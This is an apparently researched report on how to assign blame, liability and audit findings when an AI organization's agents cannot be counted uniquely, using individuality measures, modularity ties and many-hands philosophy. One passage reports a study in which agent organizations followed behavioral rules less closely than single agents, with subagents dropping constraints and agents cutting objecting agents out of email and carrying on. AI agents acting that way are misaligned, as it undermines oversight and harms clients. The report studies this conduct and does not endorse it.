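# Assigning Responsibility in AI Organizations When the Number of Agents Is Not Settled

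## AI organizations, responsibility, and why the agents may have no single count

An AI organization is a group of AI agents that divide a task and pass work to one another, with or without human managers. When such a group causes harm, for instance by releasing a fraudulent payment, someone has to be the responsible party, meaning the person, company or AI agent that must answer for the harm, pay for it or change. Courts, insurers and internal investigators normally list those involved and then ask what each knew and did.

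An organization's AI agents may be harder to list than its people, because one model can run as a thousand copies, the copies can share a memory, and an agent can start other agents and take over their results. Researchers have built formal methods that find the boundaries of agents from data instead of an organization chart, but these methods sometimes return several different counts. People still need to assign liability and moral responsibility and conduct audits when the count is unsettled. The relevant research is scattered across fields. Philosophers have studied harms done by groups, company lawyers have studied firms inside firms, and network scientists have studied the ambiguity in the count.

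### What an AI organization consists of

A large language model is a trained program that reads and writes text. Each running copy is an instance, with its own task and its own context, which is the text it is working from. One instance cannot read another's context unless something connects them. The program around an instance, called the harness, passes it messages, stores its notes and lets it use tools such as a search engine or a payment system.

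*Aligning AI Teams* (2026), a study of groups of language models working together, describes one such arrangement. The user writes a single configuration file with each agent's model, role, tools, first tasks and connections to other agents. An orchestrator, in this case a conventional program, then runs the agents in a loop. Each agent has a queue of events, which are tasks or messages from other agents, and each event prompts it to act. Any message it sends becomes an event in the recipient's queue. An idle agent resumes when a new event arrives.

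In other systems, an agent orchestrates the work. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, built a software team in which a project-manager agent receives a product description, splits the work into tickets and assigns them to coding agents. A subagent is an agent that takes on part of another agent's task, as these coding agents do. The coding agents also approve or reject one another's changes to a shared codebase. The researchers also built an AI consultancy in which managers, specialists and "interns" email one another to prepare a proposal for a client.

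The researchers ran both organizations, and single agents using the same model, on 12 tasks in which profit and good conduct conflict. The organizations did better on the business goals but followed the developer's published rules of behavior less closely. With the model Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than the organizations on a seven-point ethics scale, and 2.27 points higher once the researchers removed outright refusals. The transcripts suggest some of the reasons. Subagents reasoned about a narrow part of the problem and dropped constraints that applied to the whole. When some agents in the consultancy refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and carried on, so the agent that collected the contributions was less likely to refuse. An investigator examining the resulting proposal would find agents that objected, agents that excluded the objectors,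 and an agent that combined the contributions.

The number of agents depends on what one counts. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) identifies an agent with its configuration, which consists of its model, prompt or persona, tools and method of choosing words. The paper counts agents separately from agent calls, which are the individual times the system runs an agent. Three agents that debate for four rounds make twelve calls. If all three run on the same model, it is also defensible to count them as one agent. A developer looking for a training flaw has good reason to count models, since every instance of a model inherits the flaw. Someone trying to establish who knew what will care more about which instances shared a context or memory.

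Designers can also set boundaries between agents deliberately. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) follows the model of human institutions and separates duties by controlling which information each agent can reach, with a different memory for each role. An investigator would want to know these boundaries because they constrain the agents, but they show only what the designer permitted. Two agents on the same side of a boundary may hardly interact, while two on opposite sides may depend on each other for every decision. This report therefore uses "component" for the smallest unit that the records distinguish, usually one instance. The term leaves open how components group into agents.

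### Four senses of responsibility, and what an audit is

To call someone responsible for a harm can mean four things, which ordinary speech runs together.

Saying that someone is responsible for a harm can mean that they caused it. A storm is responsible for a flood only in this sense. It can also mean that they deserve blame, which normally requires that they knew or should have known what they were doing, could have done otherwise, and can respond to reasons. People disagree about whether any AI system meets that last condition. A person may also owe compensation without deserving blame. A dog's owner, for example, may have to pay for a bite that no amount of care would have prevented. Finally, a person may have a duty to prevent or report a harm, as a lifeguard does, or a bank clerk who must report suspicious transfers. That duty exists before anything goes wrong, and a person can fail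 in it even if nobody is hurt.

In AI organizations, as elsewhere, causing a harm, deserving blame for it, owing compensation and having a duty to prevent it can fall on different parties. Suppose a records agent enters the wrong date and a scheduling agent then cancels a patient's operation. Both agents helped cause the cancellation, but perhaps neither deserves blame. The hospital or a vendor may owe compensation even so, and a human supervisor may have had a duty to check cancellations. Of the four, blame depends most directly on where one party ends and the next begins, because judging blame involves deciding whether the same party both knew and acted.

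In an audit, someone who did not do the work examines records to establish what happened and whether it met a standard. An AI organization's records are messages, tool calls, stored notes, configuration files and model versions. An auditor can learn from them that instance 14 received a warning at 10:02 and that instance 15 approved a payment at 10:05. To conclude that an agent approved a payment it knew to be bad, the auditor also needs grounds for treating the two instances as one agent. The same need motivates the argument that the law must be able to identify AI agents.

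### Finding individuals in data

Boundary detection finds agents from data on how components influence or predict one another. A group that such a method counts as one agent is called an individual. *The information theory of individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2020) offers a very general version of the idea.

Krakauer and colleagues take up a problem from biology, where researchers constantly speak of individuals but agree little on what they are. The usual signs are membranes and reproduction, but most workers in many ant species never reproduce, and a virus consists largely of factors that its host cell encodes. Krakauer and colleagues imagine visitors to an exoplanet who must pick out the living individuals from measurements, with almost no idea what form of life to expect. They propose that an individual is an aggregate that carries information from its past into its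 future. A collection of parts is a candidate if its later state can be predicted well from its present state. They explicitly want the definition to cover cultural and technological systems, so it is fair to try it on an AI organization.

The quantity they use is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another:

I(S; R) = H(S) + H(R) − H(S, R)

H is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a toss of a two-headed coin has 0. H(S, R) is the uncertainty about S and R together. If S and R are independent, their joint uncertainty is the sum of their separate uncertainties, and the mutual information is zero. If R always copies S, knowing one removes all uncertainty about the other, so the mutual information equals H(S).

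Krakauer and colleagues divide everything measured at time n into a system, Sₙ, and an environment, Eₙ, and ask what each contributes to predicting the system's next state, Sₙ₊₁. They define three measures:

- A* = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ), organismal individuality: how much the system's present state reveals about its next state.
- A = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ | Eₙ), colonial individuality: how much the system's present state adds for an observer who already knows the environment.
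- nC = I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ | Sₙ), environmental determination: how much the environment adds for an observer who already knows the system.

A toy calculation shows how they differ. Suppose an agent's state is a single bit, equally likely to be on or off, and each incoming message is an independent fair coin toss. In the last case below, the environment is instead a shared log that contains a copy of the agent's bit.

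| What the agent does next | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its previous state | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copies the latest message | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Switches state on heads, stays put on tails | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Keeps its previous state, which the shared log also holds | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that keeps its state has a memory, and one that copies messages is a relay. The switching agent's next state is fully predictable from its current state and the message together, but not at all from either alone. The agent with the shared log is harder to classify, which matters for AI organizations because their agents routinely write notes to a common store. Under A* the memory counts as the agent's own, but under A it counts as part of the surroundings. Krakauer and colleagues recognize this ambiguity and divide the information into four parts: what only the system holds, what only the environment holds,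 what both hold, and what arises only from the two in combination. They acknowledge that how to calculate these parts is disputed.

The measures are numerical, so individuality comes in degrees, and one group of components can be more of an individual than another. Individuality can also appear at several levels at once, with individuals inside individuals. Krakauer and colleagues regard both properties as strengths, but they make it harder to list the responsible parties.

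The measures also don't determine where a system's boundary lies. With six components, there are already 62 ways to choose a system and leave the rest as environment, by the formula 2ⁿ − 2 in *A coarse-graining account of individuality*. Choosing the system with the highest A* or A would not settle the boundary, because both measures rise or stay level as components are added, so no group scores higher than a larger group that contains it. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that locating precise boundaries would require an added penalty on size. In *The Information Theory of Individuality*, an earlier version of the work, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) suggest widening the boundary until a further addition no longer improves the prediction. For an animal, this would mean including its metabolism, which helps to predict the animal, but not a second animal's limbs. They add that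 no grouping may stand out, and call this possibility a "very intriguing instance of a non-individualistic dynamical system".

Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025), in *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, applied the organismal measure to simulated species and normalized each group's score by its size. At low mutation rates, groups of three to nine species scored above single species, but close to the rate at which stable populations disappear, single species scored highest. The comparison depends on the decision to adjust for size, which is reasonable but does not follow from the data.

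In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) also used mutual information between earlier and later states, here to test whether a set of language-model agents was a mere collection or an integrated whole. The agents played a guessing game with no direct communication and very little feedback about the group's result. Giving the agents personas produced stable differences between them, and the wording of the prompts could turn an aggregate into an integrated collective. An operator could therefore change how many individuals a detector finds by editing a prompt, without changing any instance or connection.

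### Nested, overlapping and tied answers

Three kinds of output make trouble for anyone who needs a list of agents.

Some answers include individuals nested inside other individuals. For example, a software team might have a project manager and three coders, one of which starts two subagents to search old files. That coder and its subagents may predict their own joint future well, and so may the whole team. If both do, a method that allows levels will report both, just as Krakauer and colleagues want it to report both the ant and the colony. If a subagent then deletes a customer's database, the act takes place inside the subagent, the coder's group and the team, which are all individuals.

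Agents can also overlap. In *Specific and Complete Local Integration of Patterns in Bayesian Networks*, Biehl, Ikegami and Polani (2017) count a pattern of events as a single entity if its parts make one another more probable however the pattern is divided. The two halves of a soap bubble pass this test together, but half a bubble and a rock on the ground do not. In two small example systems, they found that they could sometimes divide a system's history in more than one way at a given level, so that entities shared parts. In an AI organization, a fraud checker running as one instance with one memory might serve both a payments team and a refunds team. Its memory helps to predict what each team does next. The definition allows the checker to be part of two individuals, and a lapse by the checker then counts as a lapse by both.

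Many methods return a partition, which places each component in exactly one group. *Complex Networks and Symmetry I* (2010), a review, notes that some methods for finding communities in networks look for one best partition, some return communities nested inside one another, and some allow communities to overlap. Requiring a partition forces the shared checker into one group without making its position any clearer.

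*Invariant Graph Partition Comparison Measures* (Ball and Geyer-Schulz, 2018) discusses a five-node network that fits this case. Nodes 1 and 2 are linked, nodes 4 and 5 are linked, and node 3 is linked to all four. By modularity, a standard score for partitions, the best division groups node 3 with either pair. These two options are tied partitions, since both score 1/9, while leaving node 3 by itself scores 0. If node 3 is the fraud checker, one partition places its lapse inside the payments team's individual and the other inside the refunds team's. The choice between them is underdetermined, meaning that the evidence and the method together do not settle it, even when the evidence is complete.

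Other approaches to boundaries have similar gaps. One well-known method looks for a Markov blanket, a set of states that statistically screens the inside of a system from the outside. Biehl and colleagues point out that the method offers no way to choose between several such divisions when they conflict.

### The six-agent example

A slightly larger case shows how much can depend on a tie. Six AI agents handle a company's outgoing payments, and a different vendor supplies and insures each one. The agents form a ring, numbered 1 to 6 in order, and each exchanges work only with its two neighbors. Agent 1 learns that an account is fraudulent, agent 2 releases a payment to it, and the company loses $600,000.

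If agents 1 and 2 are parts of one individual, that individual arguably knew about the fraud and paid anyway, whereas if they belong to different individuals, one knew and the other paid. The vendors and their insurers will have a stake in which description is correct.

Modularity can stand in for a detector here, since the sums are short enough to do by hand. It is a cruder tool than the measures of Krakauer and colleagues: they follow the components' states through time, whereas modularity takes a fixed pattern of links. The formula compares the share of all links that fall inside a group with the share one would expect if links fell at random among agents with the same numbers of links. The ring has 6 links, and each adds one to the link count of two agents, so the link counts sum to 12:

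Q = sum over groups of [ (links inside the group / 6) − (sum of the members' link counts / 12)² ]

A pair of neighbors has 1 link inside it, and its members' link counts sum to 4, so it contributes 1/6 − (4/12)² = 1/6 − 1/9 = 1/18. Three pairs score 3 × 1/18 = 1/6.

A triple of neighbors has 2 links inside it, and its members' link counts sum to 6, so it contributes 2/6 − (6/12)² = 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. Two triples together score 2 × 1/12 = 1/6.

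No other division scores as high. Cutting the ring into k groups of neighbors, with k at least 2, breaks k links, and if the groups are equal in size, the score is 1 − k/6 − 1/k. Unequal groups score less, as do groups that combine agents with a gap between them. The formula gives 1/6 at k = 2 and k = 3, and less at every higher k. One group containing all six agents scores 0, and six separate agents score −1/6.

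There are two ways to cut the ring into pairs of neighbors and three ways to cut it into triples, so five partitions tie for first place:

| Partition | Individuals | Agents 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (12)(34)(56) | 3 | together |
| (23)(45)(61) | 3 | apart |
| (123)(456) | 2 | together |
| (234)(561) | 2 | apart |
| (345)(612) | 2 | together |

There are two or three individuals, and the method does not settle which number is correct or whether the agent that knew and the agent that paid were parts of the same thing.

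### Why identical copies invite ties

Five partitions tie for two reasons. Symmetry gives the two divisions into pairs the same score as each other, and likewise the three divisions into triples. Pairs tie with triples because of the arithmetic of modularity on a ring of six.

The symmetry argument is general. Suppose that swapping certain components leaves the organization's dynamics unchanged, meaning that the probabilities of moving from one joint state to another stay the same. A score that ignores labels depends only on the dynamics and the grouping, so if we make the same swap in any partition, the new partition scores in the swapped organization what the original partition scored in the original one. Since the swap leaves the dynamics unchanged, both partitions have the same score in the original organization. If one has the best score, so does the other, and they are different partitions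 unless the swap maps the partition onto itself.

In the ring, the swap can be a rotation by one place, where agent 1 takes agent 2's position, agent 2 takes agent 3's, and so on. This turns (12)(34)(56) into (23)(45)(61). It also turns (123)(456) into (234)(561), which a second rotation turns into (345)(612). The vendors' names and the insurance policies don't affect this, because they are only labels for the purposes of the score.

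The argument applies to several detectors. Ball and Geyer-Schulz, in *Weak Invariants of Actions of the Automorphism Group of a Graph*, identify modularity as a quantity that a network's symmetries leave unchanged, and accept that choosing among the resulting solutions is somewhat arbitrary. Biehl's thesis, *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017), works out how the score behind the soap-bubble test behaves when components change places, and uses symmetry to explain the pattern of partitions in small systems. The argument would also apply to a size-adjusted version of Krakauer's measures, provided the adjustment depends only on the number of components in a group.

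Symmetry does not always produce a tie, because the best partition may be one that the swap leaves unchanged, such as a single group containing everything. A tie caused by symmetry also does not always leave the number of agents in doubt. For a ring of 36 nodes, Ball and Geyer-Schulz found six best partitions, each with six chains of six nodes, and each a rotation of the others. All six partitions have the same number of groups, so only the membership is unsettled. In the six-agent ring, both are unsettled, because partitions into pairs happen to score the same as partitions into triples.

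Symmetry arises easily in AI organizations. Two human clerks with the same job title still differ in memory, habit and skill, but if an operator starts five instances of one model with the same prompt, the same tools and equivalent connections, the instances can change places without changing how the organization works. This symmetry holds even if agent 1 received a warning on a particular day and agent 3 did not. Their states differed that day, but the dynamics cover every state the agents could have been in, including the one where agent 3 receives the warning and treats it just as agent 1 would have.

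More data will not break a tie of this kind, because the partitions tie on the true probabilities, and longer logs only give better estimates of those. In a short log, chance will usually put one partition slightly ahead, and a log from another week may put a different one ahead. The gap shrinks toward zero as the logs grow. If a vendor's liability depended on that gap, chance would decide it. An investigator can tell copies apart by intervening on one of them, but that does not show where an individual ends.

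A different score can separate the pairs from the triples. Giving the second term of the modularity formula slightly more weight makes the pairs score higher, and giving it slightly less makes the triples score higher. The rotations remain tied either way, and the logs don't determine which weight to use. *Incompatibility boundaries for properties of community partitions* (Browet, Hendrickx and Sarlette, 2016) proves that no scoring function can have all four of these desirable properties: the score varies smoothly with the strength of the links; multiplying every link by the same constant leaves the ranking of partitions unchanged; every partition is the unique best for some network; and a partition that scores higher than another still does so after the links change in ways that fit it better and the other worse.

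They also found a way out, which is to drop the requirement that the partition into single nodes be a possible result. This matters little for most uses of network analysis, but it matters a lot for counting agents, because that partition represents the answer that every running instance is its own agent, which many people would have assumed at the outset. Modularity doesn't meet the requirement either. It always gives one all-inclusive group a score of 0 and a division into single nodes a lower score, so it could never have reported six agents in the ring, whatever the links. Part of the doubt about the count therefore comes from the choice of detector, and someone who thinks six is the obvious answer has grounds for rejecting modularity.

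Evidence on how often exact ties occur outside worked examples is mixed, and it comes from networks other than AI organizations. *Heuristic Modularity Maximization Algorithms for Community Detection Rarely Return an Optimal Partition* (2023) reports that 89% of 80 networks had a single best partition by modularity. When a network had several, they often differed only in where a very few nodes belonged, although in one comparison one best partition merged five groups that the other kept separate. In *The Impact of Graph Symmetry on Clustering*, Ball and Geyer-Schulz (2018) examined 1,699 networks and found symmetry in over 70% of them. In more than 22% of the 1,254 symmetric networks, or roughly one in six of all the networks, the symmetry altered the best partition they had found, so at least one other partition scored equally well. Neither collection was a random sample. Teams of interchangeable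 AI copies ought to be more symmetric than social or biological networks, but nobody seems to have measured this.

Near ties are much more common than exact ones. *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (2009) examines a ring of k tight clusters, each joined to the next by one link. If the best partition merges the clusters in pairs, at least 2^(k/2) partitions score within 10% of the maximum. With 40 clusters, that is more than a million partitions. An auditor working from finite, noisy logs often cannot tell a near tie from an exact one.

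## The problem of many hands, and what changes when the hands cannot be counted

Blame was hard to assign in organizations long before anyone had trouble counting their members. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the results. The usual answers were to blame whoever was at the top of the hierarchy or everyone together. Thompson thought both answers distorted the idea of responsibility, and preferred to judge each official by what they had caused and had been free to avoid.

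Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, 2022) returns to the four levels at which it arises. A company produces software without any one person being responsible for all the decisions. Within the company, separate groups write separate modules, often on top of outsiders' code. The finished program depends on other programs, and it runs on hardware that may also be at fault. Machine learning adds to the problem because a developer can start from a pretrained model that many people have already worked on. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing the resulting harms as a technical challenge that people can meet.

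Their optimism makes sense if a culprit exists and is hard to find. Van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart (2015) define a worse problem, in which one can reasonably hold a collective morally responsible for an outcome but cannot reasonably hold any of its members responsible (quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of their book, *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*). Better records would not help, since they would only confirm that no member is to blame. Duijf and Van De Putte (2021), in *The problem of no hands*, distinguish this problem from the difficulty of finding a culprit. They use the term "responsibility void" for a group decision for which no member can be held responsible.

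### How every member can have an excuse

Blame for a harm normally requires a causal contribution, knowledge, control and wrongdoing. Each of these conditions can fail for every member of a group at once.

A test for causation can fail when a harm has more causes than it needed. *Being implicated* describes three passers-by who each hear a man calling from under a fallen beam. Two people could move the beam, but one could not. Each passer-by walks on, unaware of the others, and the man dies. Since the other two walked on, no passer-by could have saved him by stopping to help. If a cause is something without which the harm would not have happened, none of them caused the death.

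Lawyers and philosophers address this with the NESS test, which counts conduct as a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the harm. The first two people walking on was sufficient for the man's death, because the third could not move the beam alone. The second person's conduct alone would not have been sufficient, because the first and third could have moved the beam together. The first person's conduct is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the conduct of the other two.

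In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) discusses a related excuse, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If this excuses one person, it also excuses everyone who could have replaced them, so nobody is responsible. Thompson observes that the excuse is more common in organizations than in private life because their members are often interchangeable. Identical copies of an AI model are more interchangeable than any official.

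People may miss a danger because the knowledge needed to recognize it is divided among them. A nurse may know that a patient is allergic to penicillin, and a pharmacist may know that a new tablet contains it, without either knowing what the other knows. Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive who did not foresee a particular slip is still at fault if slips of that kind were likely, for example because the company rewarded staff for finishing fast.

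*Voids or Fragmentation*, by Braham and van Hees, describes a case where control is missing. Two friends arrange to meet but forget to say where. There are two equally likely places, each friend picks one, and they miss each other. Each is responsible for going where they went, but neither is responsible for the failure to meet, because neither could have made it less likely by choosing the other place.

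The condition of wrongdoing is the hardest to argue about because faults vary in seriousness. Everyone in a chain may have followed a reasonable instruction or committed only a small lapse. Thompson, who wants to pursue individual blame much further than organizations usually do, concedes that the harm from an oil spill or a financial crisis can exceed the sum of what one could fairly blame on the individuals.

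### Blaming the group, its members or its overseers

If no member is to blame, perhaps the group is. The philosopher Peter French defended this view for corporations, and Christian List and Philip Pettit developed it in their book *Group Agency* (2011). An important argument for it is the discursive dilemma, which Duijf and Van De Putte illustrate with a committee of three. The committee will interview a job candidate only if a majority finds that the candidate meets each of three criteria.

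| Question | Member A | Member B | Member C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the candidate a good researcher? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can the candidate teach well? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Will the candidate do the administrative work? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Do all three answers favor an invitation? | No | No | No | Yes |

Each criterion passes by two votes to one, so the committee invites a candidate whom every member would have rejected. Da Silva (2024) recounts Pettit's own version in *Responsibility Gaps*, in which an employee-owned firm cuts pay to fund safety measures although every member of its committee opposes the cut. Pettit argues that we cannot hold the members responsible for a decision each of them opposed, so either the group is responsible or nobody is. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, holds more generally that some organized groups are moral agents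 whose responsibility goes beyond that of their members. This would support civil and even criminal liability for corporations.

Braham and van Hees dispute the example. Members A, B and C could each have voted no on all three criteria, which was the best way to avoid the invitation. Since none of them did, all three are responsible. The void appears only if some rule forbids voting against one's honest opinion, so Braham and van Hees call it a normative void. They doubt that such a rule binds committee members. The rule is easier to defend for AI agents, because an operator who uses three of them to check payments presumably wants honest reports. By requiring honesty, the operator rules out the one vote that would have avoided the bad result, which brings back Pettit's void.

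Duijf and Van De Putte agree that the committee's procedure avoids voids if members may vote insincerely, but they prove that some other procedures do not. A procedure is safe if a yes on any given criterion always pushes the decision the same way, as it does in the committee's procedure. A panel that blocks a payment when exactly one of two warning signs is present does not meet this condition. Reporting a sign could cause the block or prevent it, depending on the other votes, so a member may have had no vote that was better for avoiding the outcome.

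Responsibility voids can also come from beliefs. If every member reasonably but mistakenly rules out the circumstances in which another choice would have helped, none of them is at fault. Braham and van Hees once treated these epistemic voids as too peculiar to worry about, but they now find that argument unconvincing outside committees.

Some objections to blaming the group are about fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* describes the worry that group blame is unjust to members who did not directly cause the harm. Thompson adds that individual members suffer the consequences of any sanction, and individual officials must carry out any reform. A court can fine an organization without deciding whether it is a moral agent, and Thompson objects only to holding the organization alone responsible.

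*What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* argues that a random collection of people, such as bystanders who fail to cooperate, is not a separate entity that could bear blame of its own. List's argument likewise covers only groups organized enough to be agents, so applying it to an AI organization requires first establishing which of the organization's groups are agents.

The alternative is to hold members responsible for their own parts. Braham and van Hees show that this can leave responsibility fragmented, meaning that the people responsible for an outcome are responsible for different features of it. In their example, a hiring committee is tied between Ben, Alice and Charlie, and the chair breaks the tie by voting for Ben. Ben and Alice work in the same field, and Charlie works in another. The member who voted for Alice is responsible for the department hiring in that field, but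 not for its hiring a man. The member who voted for Charlie is responsible for the department hiring a man, but not for its hiring in that field.

Braham and van Hees prove that when a decision has at least three possible outcomes, any procedure that rules out both voids and fragmentation has a dictator, a member who can force any outcome regardless of what the others do. Shared decisions therefore risk one or the other, and they would rather accept fragmentation. Fragmentation leaves people arguing over whose part was larger, which is a matter of calculating shares.

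Thompson proposes getting past both difficulties by assigning duties in advance. After a disaster, investigators separate structural defects in the organization from individuals' errors. The organization then names people to monitor and correct the structure, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they fail. These overseers must be independent but also know the organization well, two requirements that are hard to combine because the best inside knowledge comes from friends inside. Thompson acknowledges that this remedy for too many hands adds more hands, though with more exactly defined duties.

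The commission that investigated the September 11, 2001 attacks shows how the first step can go wrong. It interviewed hundreds of people and wrote a 567-page report, but chose not to blame any individual. One of its chairs later explained that a list of bad actors would have broken up the commission. Thompson considers this a serious loss because people who face such decisions later learn less from a report that leaves out who decided what.

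Van de Poel and colleagues also want to settle duties beforehand, and propose that the people affected help design the procedure for distributing them. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that people who disagree about what makes a distribution fair have little reason to expect that they will agree on a fair one.

### A gap that comes and goes with the partition

All these proposals start from a list of members. Thompson looks for responsible individuals among an organization's staff, List asks whether a given group qualifies as an agent, and Braham and van Hees begin their mathematics with a fixed set of players. This causes no problems with human beings, because each has a separate body and nobody disputes how many sat on the committee. There is no such list for the six-agent example, in which agent 1 learns that an account is fraudulent and agent 2 pays $600,000 into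 it.

Suppose agent 1 had no instruction to pass on what it learned, and agent 2 had no reason to check. Neither was careless, so the remaining question is whether anyone knowingly released a fraudulent payment. Under the partition (23)(45)(61), the individual (61) knew about the fraud, but the individual (23) paid. Under (234)(561), (561) knew, but (234) paid. The six agents together did both, so if one can hold the whole organization responsible, this is the problem of many hands as van de Poel and colleagues define it.

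Under (12)(34)(56), however, the individual (12) had the information and released the payment. So did (123) under (123)(456), and (612) under (345)(612). If individuals of this kind can be responsible at all, one of them meets the conditions under each of these partitions, and there is no responsibility gap. The messages, the payment and the loss are the same under all five partitions, so even complete records would not settle whether a gap exists. Such records would solve Thompson's original problem, and in van de Poel's they would at least show that no member was to blame.

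The result also depends on an attribution rule, which determines whose acts and knowledge count as those of a larger body. The calculation above uses the rule that an individual knows whatever any of its components has learned. People apply a similar rule to one another. For example, they have little sympathy for a banker who reads a fraud warning in the morning and forgets it by the afternoon.

A stricter rule would require the information to have reached the component that acted. Agent 2 never received it, so under that rule nobody knowingly paid, and the gap remains under any partition. A looser rule would pool everything known anywhere in the ring, so the organization as a whole knew under any partition. The choice of partition matters for rules in between, which pool knowledge within an individual but not between individuals. Courts face a similar choice when they decide whether to combine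 what a company's employees know.

There is a good argument for the stricter rule here. Modularity, the score that produced the five partitions, groups agents by their links, and a link between agents 1 and 2 does not prove that any warning passed along it. A detector based on how agents predict one another's behavior might give better grounds for pooling, but inferring knowledge from prediction would still require a further argument.

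A change of partition can affect whether an agent had a better option, as well as what it knew. Suppose the two friends who missed each other were two instances of one model, sent to collect a parcel from a courier who will hand it over only if both are present. If we count them as two individuals, neither had a better option, so there is a responsibility void. If we count them as one, that individual could have guaranteed success by sending both its parts to the same place. It did not take this better option, so it is responsible.

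That verdict is fair only if the combined individual could have coordinated its parts. If the instances had no way to communicate, it could not have taken the better option. An investigator free to choose the partition could remove any void by merging parties until one of them had done everything. That party would be a dictator in the terms of Braham and van Hees's theorem, but only because of how the investigator had drawn the boundaries. Before blaming a merged individual, someone therefore has to check that it had the control that blame requires. A high score for the grouping does not establish this.

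### If only people and companies can be responsible

Many people would reply that it doesn't matter how the AI is divided into agents, because AI agents cannot be responsible for anything. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) take this position on moral and legal responsibility in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*. They point out that no legal system recognizes AI systems as persons, and in their view such systems cannot choose to act otherwise than they do. Cooper and colleagues repeat Nissenbaum's comparison with a shooting, in which the bullet is part of the cause but nobody blames it. On this view, the only parties who could be responsible in the six-agent example are the vendors, the company that used the agents, and their staff, and these can be counted in the ordinary way.

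For many purposes the reply is right. If one company runs all six agents, and the law makes it pay for whatever its software does, it owes the same $600,000 under every partition. A manager who switched off the fraud alerts is to blame for doing so, however many agents there were.

It fails where the responsibility of a person or company is defined by what an AI agent did or knew. Suppose vendor 2's insurance policy excludes losses that its agent causes knowingly. If "its agent" means the individual to which agent 2 belongs, the insurer can refuse to pay under (12)(34)(56) but not under (23)(45)(61). The outcome depends on the partition even though every party to the dispute is a company. The insurer could avoid this by basing the exclusion on agent 2's own log, but then knowledge divided between agents would never trigger the exclusion.

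How much blame a human supervisor deserves can also depend on the boundaries between agents. A supervisor who reasonably believed that one agent both screened accounts and paid them would expect a warning to affect the payment, while a supervisor who knew that separate agents did the two jobs should have made sure that warnings got through. Because blame here depends on what the supervisor had reason to believe, no one is automatically excused when two ways of dividing the system into agents are equally well supported, though it becomes harder to say what a competent supervisor should have believed.

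This problem can arise in Porter and colleagues' scheme. They allow AI systems to be causes and to have tasks, and they mention AI swarms as a possible further kind of actor, either an aggregate of systems or a single system taken as a whole. Anyone who assigns a task to a swarm has to know which of these it is.

The premise that AI systems cannot be responsible is also disputed. List (2021), in *Group agency and artificial intelligence*, tentatively argues that they might qualify as responsible agents under certain conditions, as corporations might. Alternatively, a person or company could agree to take over liability for what an AI system does. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, replies to List that such agreements could plausibly fill a gap only by applying rules of group responsibility that are already independently justified. An agreement would also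 have to specify which system's conduct it covers. In the ring, that system could be agent 2 or any group that contains it.

### Whether AI adds anything new

Philosophers call it a "responsibility gap" when an AI system does harm and no human meets the conditions for blame. In *Uncovering the gap*, Llorca Albareda (2025) argues that these gaps reduce to one of two older problems, many hands or collective agency. Oimann and Tollon's *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* similarly connects the dispute about AI to older debates about responsibility.

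In a 2024 extended abstract, Llorca Albareda starts from the claim that the responsibility gap arises because nobody has the control that responsibility requires. On this account, if the AI is a moral agent that can bear responsibility, it should be understood as a responsible collective agent. If it is a moral agent that cannot bear responsibility, or is not a moral agent, the case is one of many hands. Llorca Albareda does identify some features specific to AI, including the large databases and training criteria that someone must now answer for, and the large number of systems in use.

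The reduction is persuasive about what kind of problem this is, but on either branch we have to count the agents before we can identify a responsible party. On the many-hands branch, the humans are easy to count, but dividing responsibility among them can still depend on which AI agent did what, as it did for vendor 2. On the collective branch, we have to say which collective is the agent. The ring has five tied partitions, and agent 2 belongs to a different group in each: (12), (23), (123), (234) and (612). Only three of these groups include agent 1, which knew about the fraud.

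Nested individuals cause a different problem, because the two branches can apply to the same agents at once. If a coding agent and its subagents form a responsible collective, that collective may also be a member of a software team. When the team ships a harmful program, the collective is both a candidate for blame in its own right and one of the many hands.

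## How shares of responsibility depend on where the boundaries are drawn

When several parties are responsible for one harm, a court or an insurer may need to know each party's share of the responsibility. Computer scientists and economists have formulas for this, all of which start from a list of parties. The two best-known measures, the degree of responsibility and the Shapley value, assess how much a party's conduct mattered to the outcome. Both can give different results when an investigator counts two agents as one.

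### The degree of responsibility

Suppose a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. No single voter made the difference, yet it would be odd to say that nobody's vote caused the win. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), look for the smallest change in circumstances that would have made a given vote decisive. If five of the other ten voters had switched sides, the count would have been 6–5, and the voter in question could have changed the result. They define:

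degree of responsibility = 1 / (1 + k)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on the act. In the 11–0 election k is 5, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. In a 6–5 election k is 0, so each voter on the winning side has a degree of 1. An act that did not cause the outcome has a degree of 0. The degrees need not add up to 1 (those of the six winning voters in the 6–5 election total 6), so a court could not simply use them as percentages to divide a bill.

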